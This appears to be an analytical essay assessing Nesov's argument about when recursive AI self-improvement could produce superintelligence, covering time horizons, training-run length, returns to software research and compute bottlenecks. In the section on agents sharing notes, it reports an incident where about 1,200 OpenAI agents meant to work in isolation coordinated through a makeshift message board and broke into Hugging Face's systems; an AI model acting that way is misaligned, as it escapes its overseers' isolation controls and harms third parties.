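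The pace could also fall again. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. Growth hadn't slowed by November, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year. But slower growth in compute after 2028 would probably slow the growth of time horizons too.

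The left-hand column is the relevant one for a latest date. With a long requirement, it gives 2034, two years after Nesov's window ends, and his 2050 date would become 2052.

### Teaching new skills or eliciting old ones

All of these extrapolations assume that reinforcement learning can keep adding abilities. In 2025 many researchers shared Nesov's worry that reinforcement learning only elicits what a model has already learned in pretraining. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025), the best-known paper supporting this idea, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each model many tries at every problem. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models overtook them when given enough tries, often hundreds.

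A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Reinforcement learning might raise the 1% to 90%, which is very useful, without enabling the model to solve any problem it couldn't already solve with enough tries. If that were all reinforcement learning did, practice tasks written by a model couldn't teach the next model a skill it lacked entirely, because it would never succeed at them and so would never receive a reward to learn from.

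Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer than usual, on a wider range of tasks, and it learned to solve some problems that the original model couldn't solve in any number of tries. The earlier result may therefore be partly due to short training on a narrow range of tasks. Both studies used models far smaller than today's best, and repeating the comparison with hundreds of attempts at day-long tasks would be very expensive.

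The distinction also matters less for long tasks than it seems to. Suppose a project has 100 steps and fails if any one of them does. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about one project in 38,000. At 99% per step, it will finish more than one in three. Training that only made the model more reliable at steps it already knew would therefore make a practically impossible project feasible. Much of the growth in time horizons could come from this kind of improvement, which would still count towards automating research. This argument and AI's recent results in mathematics make the pessimistic view of 2025 look much weaker, though they don't show that practice can teach a model which problems are worth solving.

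### If people have to stay in the loop

Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could produce the judgement to choose problems. If they can't, the company says, getting further might require a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer, the neural network design behind all the leading models. It considers such a stall unlikely. It also argues that progress would keep accelerating if people focused on setting directions, which is a few per cent of the work, and left the rest to AI.

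That would be enough for the middle of Nesov's argument. Many robotics tasks have a clear measure of success, and companies could mass-produce robots while people still chose the research problems. The last stage would be doubtful, because it relies on research speeding up in proportion to a thousandfold growth in compute. If people must do 5% of the work at human speed, research can never go more than 20 times as fast, however many chips there are. A discovery that needed 100 years of research would then take at least five years, and one that needed 1,000 years would take at least fifty. Starting from 2040, the harder discovery would not arrive before about 2090 unless the human share of the work shrank further or many more people worked on it.

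## How quickly automated researchers would learn and invent

Even if people no longer took part in AI research, automated researchers would have to wait for their successors to finish training. A language model's skills are in its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts, and these normally stay fixed while people use the model. The model can read new information and reason about it during a session, but lasting improvement requires a company to train it further or train a replacement. Nesov expects such training to keep taking weeks to months, however fast the model reasons.

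Nesov's date depends on this slow learning, but METR's time horizons don't measure it. Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that a system could complete tasks of any length on METR's benchmark and still be unable to learn continually.

### One turn of the loop

Building the next model takes roughly six steps, which overlap in practice:

1. Somebody decides what the next model should be better at and which ideas deserve compute. At OpenAI, people still make these decisions.
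2. Researchers and their agents try out the ideas on a smaller scale. Agents now write much of the code, so more of the waiting is for compute. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any earlier month on record, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown a lot, so the agents can't take all the credit.
3. They prepare data, practice tasks and graders. Agents do more and more of this, but people still check it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.
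4. The company pretrains the model. This waits almost entirely on compute, and Chan and colleagues say that training runs can take three months or more.
5. The company applies reinforcement learning, which also waits on compute. Extra chips can't remove all of this wait, because the model has to finish a task before a grader can score it. If each attempt took ten hours, a thousand updates made strictly one after another would take more than a year. Companies can overlap the attempts, but the model then learns partly from the attempts of slightly older versions of itself.
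6. People test the new model and decide whether to use it. Safety problems can hold up this step and the one before. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened security.

AI could take over the steps in model development that now wait on people. According to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), training a leading model took about three months in early 2025, but one to two years passed between leading models. If everything except the training run took no time, new models could arrive roughly four to eight times as often. Any further speedup would require shorter training runs.

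METR found that AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes this as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. But if the loop can speed up four- to eightfold before training time becomes the limit, there is no reason to expect that limit to show at a twofold speed-up.

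### How long training runs last

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in July 2025 that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expected the growth to stop around 2027, when training runs would reach about nine months.

The reason for a limit is that a developer who starts later can use better chips and better algorithms. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, used this argument to put the maximum at 14 to 15 months. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and the effective compute that a given budget buys grows at a continuous rate g. A run of length L has to start L years before the date, with the technology of that time, so its total effective compute is proportional to

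L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI more recently estimated that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and hardware gives 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. Then g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, and the longest sensible run is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

The formula also implies that runs should get shorter if AI speeds up software research. If algorithms improved ninefold a year, twice today's rate in logarithmic terms, the longest sensible run would be just under five months. At ten times today's rate, it would be about one month, because the methods used in a nine-month run would be out of date after a few weeks.

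There is little public evidence on whether training runs have started to get shorter. Chan and colleagues, writing in 2026, still estimate that they take three months or more, and say there is no direct evidence on how much such slow processes would delay an explosion. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report how long their pretraining and reinforcement learning take.

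### If a turn can't get any shorter

Ord calls the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop its generation time, the term biologists use for the time between parents and their offspring. He thinks most mathematical work on intelligence explosions has neglected the loop's generation time.

The usual models treat AI progress as continuous. They set the rate of growth of a system's ability, A, to kAʳ, where k is a constant. If r is above 1, A goes to infinity at a finite date. Nobody in the field seems to expect a literal infinity. The infinity marks a point where the model must break down, after a period of extremely fast growth. Ord objects that real AI systems improve in steps, and each step takes time.

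By his theorem, ability goes to infinity by a finite date if and only if two conditions hold. The durations of infinitely many turns must add up to a finite total, and the gains from those turns must add up to infinity. If turns have a minimum length, only finitely many fit before any given date, so the first condition fails however much each turn achieves.

For example, suppose the first turn takes 12 weeks and each later turn takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many turns then fit into 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 weeks, so ability goes to infinity by the end of week 24 even if each turn adds only the same small amount. Now suppose no turn can take less than 3 weeks. The first three turns take 21 weeks, and ten more are done by the end of week 51. If each turn doubles ability, the system will then be 2¹³ = 8,192 times as capable as at the start, compared with 16 times if every turn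 had taken 12 weeks. Growth could be faster than exponential if each turn multiplied ability by more than the last, but ability would still be finite on every date.

A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth but allows an explosion in the ordinary sense of years of progress in a few months. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stopped growing, the world would still get a decade of progress every year. He thinks growth could plausibly accelerate while automation shortens each generation, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once generations can't get shorter, and then level off as the systems approach some ceiling.

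The theorem gives no dates, because it doesn't specify how long the shortest possible turn is or how much each turn achieves. Ord's survey of different loops is more useful to Nesov. Designing a successor to EUV lithography might take decades, and improving pretraining takes months. An agent can rewrite the software around it, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. But Ord expects very short loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. If he is right, fast loops can't replace slow ones, and the length of a training run matters.

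A minimum length for training cycles could also make the 2050 date too early. Nesov assumes that 1,000 times as much compute makes each cycle 1,000 times shorter. If a cycle could never take less than a week, a three-month cycle could get only 13 times shorter. If research speed depended only on the number of cycles, a discovery that needed 100 years at the starting pace would take nearly eight years even at top speed, and one that needed 1,000 years would take 77. Extra chips could still help by running more projects at once, but they would help less with discoveries that have to come one after another.

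But even if each turn takes three months, 80 fit into two decades. Slow learning therefore leads to a wait of decades only if each turn brings researchers very little closer to the missing methods.

### Ways round full retraining

Forethought concluded that retraining wouldn't block a software-only explosion. Developers can use a doubling of training efficiency to halve the length of the training run. Forethought's rough central estimate is that, without retraining, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles, and with retraining six times, since one doubling goes into shortening the training run. In a very fast scenario, where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two.

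The delay is longer if automation comes suddenly, before developers have had a reason to shorten their runs. Forethought simulated this with software that initially doubles every two to six weeks. The table gives the number of months until software efficiency becomes infinite in the model:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
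|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Ord's theorem applies here, because software in the simulation can become infinitely efficient only if retraining has no minimum time. A minimum would slow the last part of each explosion. But even the slowest case takes just over two years, compared with nearly twenty in Nesov's argument.

The two differ so much because Forethought assumes that ordinary gains in efficiency make the AI workforce proportionally more productive. After 200 days in one version of its simulation, effective training compute has grown 100-fold, and the AI researchers are 100 times as productive. Nesov, by contrast, expects models built with present methods to remain poor inventors until they have far more compute.

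Nesov may be overlooking a way to speed up training cycles without robots. Better algorithms, unlike special chips, reduce the number of operations that training requires. At Epoch AI's estimate of a threefold gain each year, training a model of fixed ability would take a thousandth of the compute after ln(1,000) / ln(3) ≈ 6.3 years. If the models of 2032 were good enough to run the loop, developers could train their equals in about a thousandth of the time by 2038, before Nesov's robot industry starts doubling in the slowest case. Epoch AI's range for the yearly gain is twofold to sixfold, so the wait could be about four to ten years. The calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate after growth in compute slows, but Nesov ties the predictable part of progress to compute.

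Developers can also improve a model without pretraining it again, by repeating the cheaper later stages, known as post-training, which include reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues mention this as a possible way round long training runs but say that it is unclear how far it can go. *Plotting AI model release cadence* counts 13 major models from Anthropic and 11 from OpenAI between the start of 2023 and mid-2026, or about one every three to four months from each company. New versions often share a pretrained model, so these numbers mostly reflect how quickly companies can repeat post-training. Repeating it speeds up learning, but each round still falls within Nesov's range of weeks to months.

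A model can also work from its context, the text in front of it, which lets it use a new result within seconds. But context is limited. Chan and colleagues put a researcher's day of work at 500,000 tokens, so a context of a million tokens would hold two days in full.

For longer projects, agents have to write notes and read them later, and they can share these notes with each other. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents could use each other's findings without being retrained.

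Notes work well for recording facts, results and plans, but less well for skills. A person can't become a good chess player just by reading about how good players think. But an automated researcher's notes don't need to contain the whole skill of research, because the model already has most of it from training. Whether notes are enough depends on whether an invention requires only the model's existing skills and written results, or also new skills that only practice can give. The best evidence on this so far comes from mathematics.

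### What AI invented in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down when a fluid starts in smooth three-dimensional motion. OpenAI's system proved that they can, and OpenAI published the proof in a form that a computer can check. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) notes that the question had been open for roughly 90 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours.

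Those 88 hours are much shorter than a normal round of model-building, so the agents presumably relied on reasoning and on sharing written results. Together they ran for 880,000 hours, or 440 working years, but many of them probably duplicated one another's work, so the length of a single line of thought is more informative. At 100 to 1,000 times human speed, 88 hours of reasoning equals 4 to 44 working years, so an AI that learns slowly can spend up to the equivalent of a mathematician's career on one problem before anyone trains its successor.

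People may deserve some of the credit. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the result controversial. According to Live Science's *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI started using the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the result is weaker evidence that AI can find a decisive new idea, but still strong evidence that it can work out the solution once it has the idea.

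In November, OpenAI released an AI-discovered algorithm for linear programming. It is closer to the kind of invention Nesov has in mind, because it is a new method. Linear programming means finding the best value of a quantity under linear constraints, such as the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional needs. Researchers already had efficient algorithms for it, but the guaranteed limit on their arithmetic steps depended on how many digits the input numbers had. They had long looked for a strongly polynomial algorithm, for which the limit depends only on the number of variables and constraints and grows no faster than some fixed power of them. Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), described finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in optimisation. OpenAI released a solution to the other on the same day.

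These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of Nesov's premise, that systems which learn slowly can't invent much sooner than people would. People had worked on both problems for decades, and AI solved them without online learning. Nesov could reply that his premise is about something harder, a long series of inventions, each of which requires mastering the one before. A single proof, however difficult, may not require such a series, but nobody knows whether inventing online learning does.

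### Proofs and experiments

A more serious reply is that mathematical results can be checked unusually well. *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports that formal verification took 17 hours after the 88-hour search. For the linear-programming algorithm, a proof guarantees the maximum number of steps without anyone running it. AI methods rarely come with such guarantees, so researchers usually have to train a large model to find out whether a new way of learning works in one.

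Small experiments use less compute, but they can mislead. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the transformer gives large gains in big training runs and relatively small ones in small runs, so a cautious researcher with little compute might have passed it over. Anthropic's agents had a similar problem when their method for supervising strong models with weak ones didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Ord adds that much recent progress has come from tasks whose answers a computer can verify, and that performance may level off on tasks without such answers.

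This difference between proofs and experiments is a reason to expect AI methods to arrive later than mathematical results, but it is less clear that the delay would be decades. If testing each idea took a three-month run, ten failures in a row would take two and a half years. Twenty years would require 80 failures in a row, and a company with enough compute could test several ideas at once. Many ideas would also fail in small experiments first. For example, a small model is enough to test whether a system still has a skill it learned last week, although success there wouldn't guarantee success in a large model.

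The history of the transformer shows how hard it is to tell a shortage of ideas from a shortage of compute. In the discussion below *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, Nesov argues that new methods will take a long time to find, saying that, in some sense, transformers took more than 60 years to invent. A reader objected that even a minimal transformer has tens of millions of parameters, so it wouldn't have been useful on earlier computers. If that is right, we can't infer much from the 60 years about how long it takes to find such an idea once the hardware is ready.

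Nesov thinks today's compute is already enough for online learning, so the missing piece is an idea. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest AI systems may be better at finding ideas than he assumes, at least when someone has stated the goal clearly and can check the answer. Online learning has a fairly clear goal, though it is expensive to test at full scale. Assuming that it won't arrive until the 2040s therefore seems very pessimistic, as an assumption should be in an argument for a latest date.

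## Whether better software can speed up its own improvement

Ordinary improvements in software might be enough to make progress accelerate, so an explosion might not require online learning or any other missing method. On Nesov's dates, that could start between 2028 and 2032, before robots had begun to multiply. This possibility is the strongest reason to think that 2050 is far too late.

### The condition for acceleration

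Economists often describe research with an equation which, for AI software, looks like this:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, which doubles when the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers. L is research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is the parallel penalty. Researchers who work at the same time often duplicate each other's work, so λ is usually below 1. If it is 0.6, doubling the researchers makes progress only 2^0.6 ≈ 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A makes its role clearer:

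growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

But the number of AI researchers wouldn't stay the same. On a fixed amount of compute C, it would rise in proportion to software efficiency, so L = C · A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate of δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are greater than 1. More chips would make research faster at every stage, but they don't affect whether it speeds up, because C doesn't appear in r. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1+λ−β. That also passes 1 exactly when λ passes β, so the threshold is the same, though other values differ.)

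If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2 and the growth rate is proportional to A^0.1. Ten doublings of A, a gain of about 1,000-fold, double the growth rate. If β = 0.75 instead, then r = 0.8, and the same ten doublings cut the growth rate to 2^(−1.5), or about 35%, of what it was.

The two cases look similar at first but diverge later. If the first doubling takes six months, all ten take a little under four years when r is 1.2 and a little over eight when r is 0.8. If nothing else limited progress, infinitely many doublings would fit into about seven and a half years with r at 1.2, while with r at 0.8 every doubling would take 11% longer than the one before.

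### Estimating r from past progress

Nobody can observe a fully automated workforce yet, but r also describes research by people. If software has improved at a steady rate while the number of researchers grew, the extra researchers must have just made up for the harder ideas. In the equation, this means that λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of software, so

r = growth rate of software / growth rate of research labour

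Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which the typical class of algorithm, inside or outside AI, got 28% more efficient a year on large problems. The numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. They advise treating this estimate with great caution. They also collect Epoch AI's estimates for particular fields, which range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles, with linear programming at 1.1 and image recognition at 1.4. Eth and Davidson's own best guess for AI software was 1 to 4, which they lowered to 0.5 to 2 if hardware stops growing.

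The most direct estimates for modern AI come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort by counting published papers and compared its growth with estimates of software progress. Their central values for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The value for language models is the highest, and its 90% interval, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields include values well below 1.

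Ho and Whitfill consider this evidence weak. Counting only papers about language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the transformer's residual connections, which owe a lot to work on image recognition. Counting only researchers at AI companies has a similar problem, because the companies also use academic ideas. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research, so including it would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise r. For output, they had only an average rate of software progress, which they had to assume was constant.

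Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how fast an explosion might be. They average the values for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and start with software that doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months. With these values, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

I am wary of the 17-month figure, because a λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of research.

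That is implausible, because people partly duplicate each other's work. With the same r but λ = 0.6, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years. The data constrain r better than they constrain λ and β separately, so they are better evidence about whether progress would accelerate than about how soon.

### A jump first, then acceleration

The pace of an explosion also depends on how fast research is going when it starts and how far software can improve before it hits a limit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates both. The simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden assume that this immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. Whether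 progress then speeds up further depends on r. They assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, which they place 6 to 16 years away at the recent pace of progress.

They find a roughly 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and a 20% chance of at least ten years' worth. For comparison, it took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. Adding time to retrain the models hardly changes these results.

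Much of the 60% comes from the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so software alone would have to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of AI progress in one year. If r were exactly 1, the pace would stay constant after the jump, and their range for the jump would still give about a 60% chance of at least a sixfold speed-up. Acceleration matters more for the ten-year result, which usually requires an r well above 1 and distant limits.

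Their median for r is 1.2, which they reach by adjusting Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition:

| Step | Median r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Image-recognition data | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training methods improve too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software advances to 2030 | 1.2 |

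The final value of r is close to the first, but only because several large and uncertain adjustments nearly cancel out. The adjustment for capability doubles r, and it rests on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the other steps would give a median of 0.6, and progress would slow down after the jump. Forethought gives a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6 and calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

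Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made a similar rough calculation and estimates about a 50% chance that a software-only explosion is feasible. He means one that adds at least five years of algorithmic progress beyond the usual trend.

### More researchers or better ones

All these calculations treat better AI researchers as equivalent to more researchers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out the awkward implication that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

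Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, all of which have to get done. AI can do some of them, and people must do the rest. As AI technology A improves, two things happen. The share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ), which is progress in capability. The work that a unit of compute can do on the automated tasks grows in proportion to A^η, which is progress in efficiency. Progress keeps accelerating only if both of these returns are above 1:

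efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Here σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. A smaller σ means this is harder, so capability has to improve faster.

Neither kind of progress can replace the other. If AI needs less compute to run but can't take on new tasks quickly enough, the tasks people still do hold up the work. If AI can do more tasks but needs just as much compute to run, the same compute is spread over more tasks and each gets less.

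Efficiency returns are the easier of the two to estimate. Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies, 0.86 a year, and gets 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. (These growth rates are continuous, so 0.92 means about 2.5-fold growth each year.)

For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons:

capability returns = k · s · g_h / ((1 − σ) · g_R)

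Horizons grow at a rate g_h of 1.93 a year, and a share s = 0.46 of this growth comes from software rather than compute. The figure for staff, g_R, is 0.86. The parameter k describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks. At its estimated value of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work people still do. With σ = 0.61, capability returns are 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

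The estimate of k comes from METR's test tasks, only 15 of which took people longer than four hours, so it is weak evidence about research projects that last months. But the estimate could be quite wrong without changing the conclusion, because capability is further from its threshold than efficiency is. For the same reason, using METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months would change little, though it would raise the capability returns to about 4.1.

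Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. In another 37%, only the capability return was above 1, and in 7% only the efficiency return was. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover sparse, noisy evidence.

### Why efficiency matters most

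In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

This is partly because the central estimate is so close to 1 that a small change can change the result, and partly because the measurements differ by more than a factor of ten. Falling prices for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science imply a growth rate of 1.17 a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Studies of training efficiency give 0.99 for language models and 0.92 for image recognition. A fourth estimate, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale of compute, gives 0.09. Tadepalli's 0.92 is a weighted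 average of the four. The highest alone would give efficiency returns of 1.36, and the lowest alone would give 0.1.

The choice of which researchers to count makes a similar difference. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, according to Tadepalli. Dividing by that rate instead of the growth rate at leading companies would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 4.4. This is the problem of borrowed ideas that Ho and Whitfill describe. The correct figure is probably between the two, since leading companies use outside research but don't depend on it entirely.

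Tadepalli's model always leaves some tasks to people, so it doesn't describe the full automation that Nesov assumes. If people had nothing left to do, the capability condition would no longer matter, leaving only the efficiency condition, which held in 56% of the simulations. The model also counts superhuman judgement about which experiments to run as an ordinary gain in efficiency, which may understate its value.

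### What this does to the 2050 date

Nesov argues that the missing methods will not come until compute has increased a thousandfold. Software could provide a similar increase, because making it 1,000 times as efficient would let the same chips run 1,000 times as many AI researchers. The table shows how long this would take if λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months, Eth and Davidson's estimate of the recent pace. It is pessimistic in assuming no jump in speed when AI takes over the research.

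| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 18% shorter | 2.4 years |
| 1.2 | 7% shorter | 3.7 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 11% longer | 8.3 years |
| 0.6 | 32% longer | 23 years |
| 0.4 | 87% longer | 295 years |

If AI takes over research in 2032 and r is above 1, the thousandfold gain comes by 2037 at the latest. If r is 0.8, it still comes by about 2040, around when Nesov's robot industry would only be starting to double every year. Software would take longer than the robots only if r were below about 0.64. The threshold of 1 therefore matters less for the 2050 date than the debate about explosions might suggest, because software that improves more and more slowly could still make the robots unnecessary.

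An upper bound can't rely on better software speeding up its own improvement. Forethought's range for r goes down to 0.4, and Tadepalli's interval for efficiency returns goes down to 0.45. At those values, software alone would take a century or more. Nesov's robots provide a way to reach the missing methods even if software progress stalls.

Past estimates of r may also be too high for a world without breakthroughs. They include progress from the transformer and other new methods, and the no-breakthrough assumption rules out more discoveries of that importance. Excluding those past discoveries would lower the measured growth of software and therefore r. The simple equation also ignores the time and compute that training runs and experiments take, and even implies that an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress at once. Ho and Whitfill point out that economists developed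 this kind of model for economies in which researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, not for a workforce that might grow a thousandfold in a few years.

On the other hand, Chan and colleagues note that most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools around a model. A more capable researcher may also be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, which would make the assumption that L = C · A too conservative.

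But if Nesov is right about slow learning, it isn't cautious enough. The historical data describe people, and doubling the number of slow-learning AI copies may add much less to invention than doubling the number of human researchers did. In Ho and Whitfill's extreme example, infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. The AI systems of 2032 would be vastly better than GPT-2, and AI's recent work in mathematics suggests that many copies of a slow learner can invent a good deal. But r could still be above 1 for people and below 1 for slow-learning AIs.

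In that case, estimates based on people are a better guide to the end of the 2050 scenario, when AI systems can learn as people do. Even if r were below 1 then, progress could be extremely fast. With 1,000 times as much compute and λ = 0.6, the equation makes research 1,000^0.6 ≈ 63 times as fast. At r = 0.8, the ten doublings that would have taken more than eight years would take about seven weeks, if training runs were fast enough. Superintelligence might therefore arrive on schedule without a software-only explosion.

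## How much software progress depends on growing compute

Most estimates of r come from years when AI companies were buying chips very quickly. Chan and colleagues point out that some of the software progress then may have happened only because compute was growing. If so, r would be lower if compute stopped growing, and progress would slow as growth in the chip supply slowed, however many AI researchers were working. Nesov assumes something like this, so his argument depends on robots.

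Compute could drive software progress in three ways. Researchers need it to run experiments. Some methods give large gains only in large training runs, so a company gains more from them as its runs grow, even if nobody invents anything new. The money that pays for chips also pays for staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies two- to threefold. Because both are growing so fast, it is hard to tell which has improved the software.

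Hiring links software progress to compute growth, but automation would weaken that link because better software would enlarge the AI workforce. A shortage of compute for experiments could still slow that workforce's research, and methods that need scale would stop producing new gains once training runs stopped growing.

### Adding researchers without adding chips

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity formula. For AI research it looks like this:

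Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for research and L is research labour. All three start at 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. The two are interchangeable at ρ = 1, while research needs both if ρ is negative.

Suppose compute stays at 1, the weights are equal and ρ is negative. As labour grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and the pace of progress approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). No amount of extra labour can push it higher. The table shows how many times faster research becomes:

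| ρ | 1,000 times the labour | 1,000,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 18 | 109 | about 1,000 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |

With 1,000 times the workforce and the same compute, a discovery that needed 100 years of research at the starting pace would take about ten years if ρ were −0.2, and more than 25 if it were −0.5. Multiplying both labour and compute by 1,000 makes research 1,000 times as fast whatever ρ is, so Nesov's robots would matter more if the ceiling were low.

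Equal weights are a convenient assumption. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimizes its costs, each input's share of spending equals its current weight. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for the other two thirds, the ceilings drop to about 58 for ρ = −0.1, 8 for −0.2 and 2 for −0.5.

Tom Davidson reports in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that economists' estimates of ρ, mostly from other industries, range from −1.2 to −0.15. One estimate for American manufacturing is about −0.4, which with equal weights would limit the speedup in research to a factor of 6. If AI research were like manufacturing, a software-only explosion would stop almost as soon as it started, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research could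 hardly get any faster.

### Why the ceiling could be higher

Davidson thinks AI research is different, with ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0. The economic estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or millions. Nobody has tested the formula near that range. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to make better use of whichever input is plentiful. Reorganising takes people years, but fast AI researchers might do it in days or weeks.

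The economic data also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson mentions a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone in their field were as good as the best employee rather than the median one.

Davidson considers any ceiling below 10 implausible. A ceiling of 6, for example, would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers, given today's chips, could make software improve only six times as fast as it does now. They could surely choose better experiments, stop failing ones early, learn more from small tests and speed up every piece of code. This is an intuition, though, and he admits that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

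A better argument is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself, and better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs to research, labor and experiments, could then grow without more chips.

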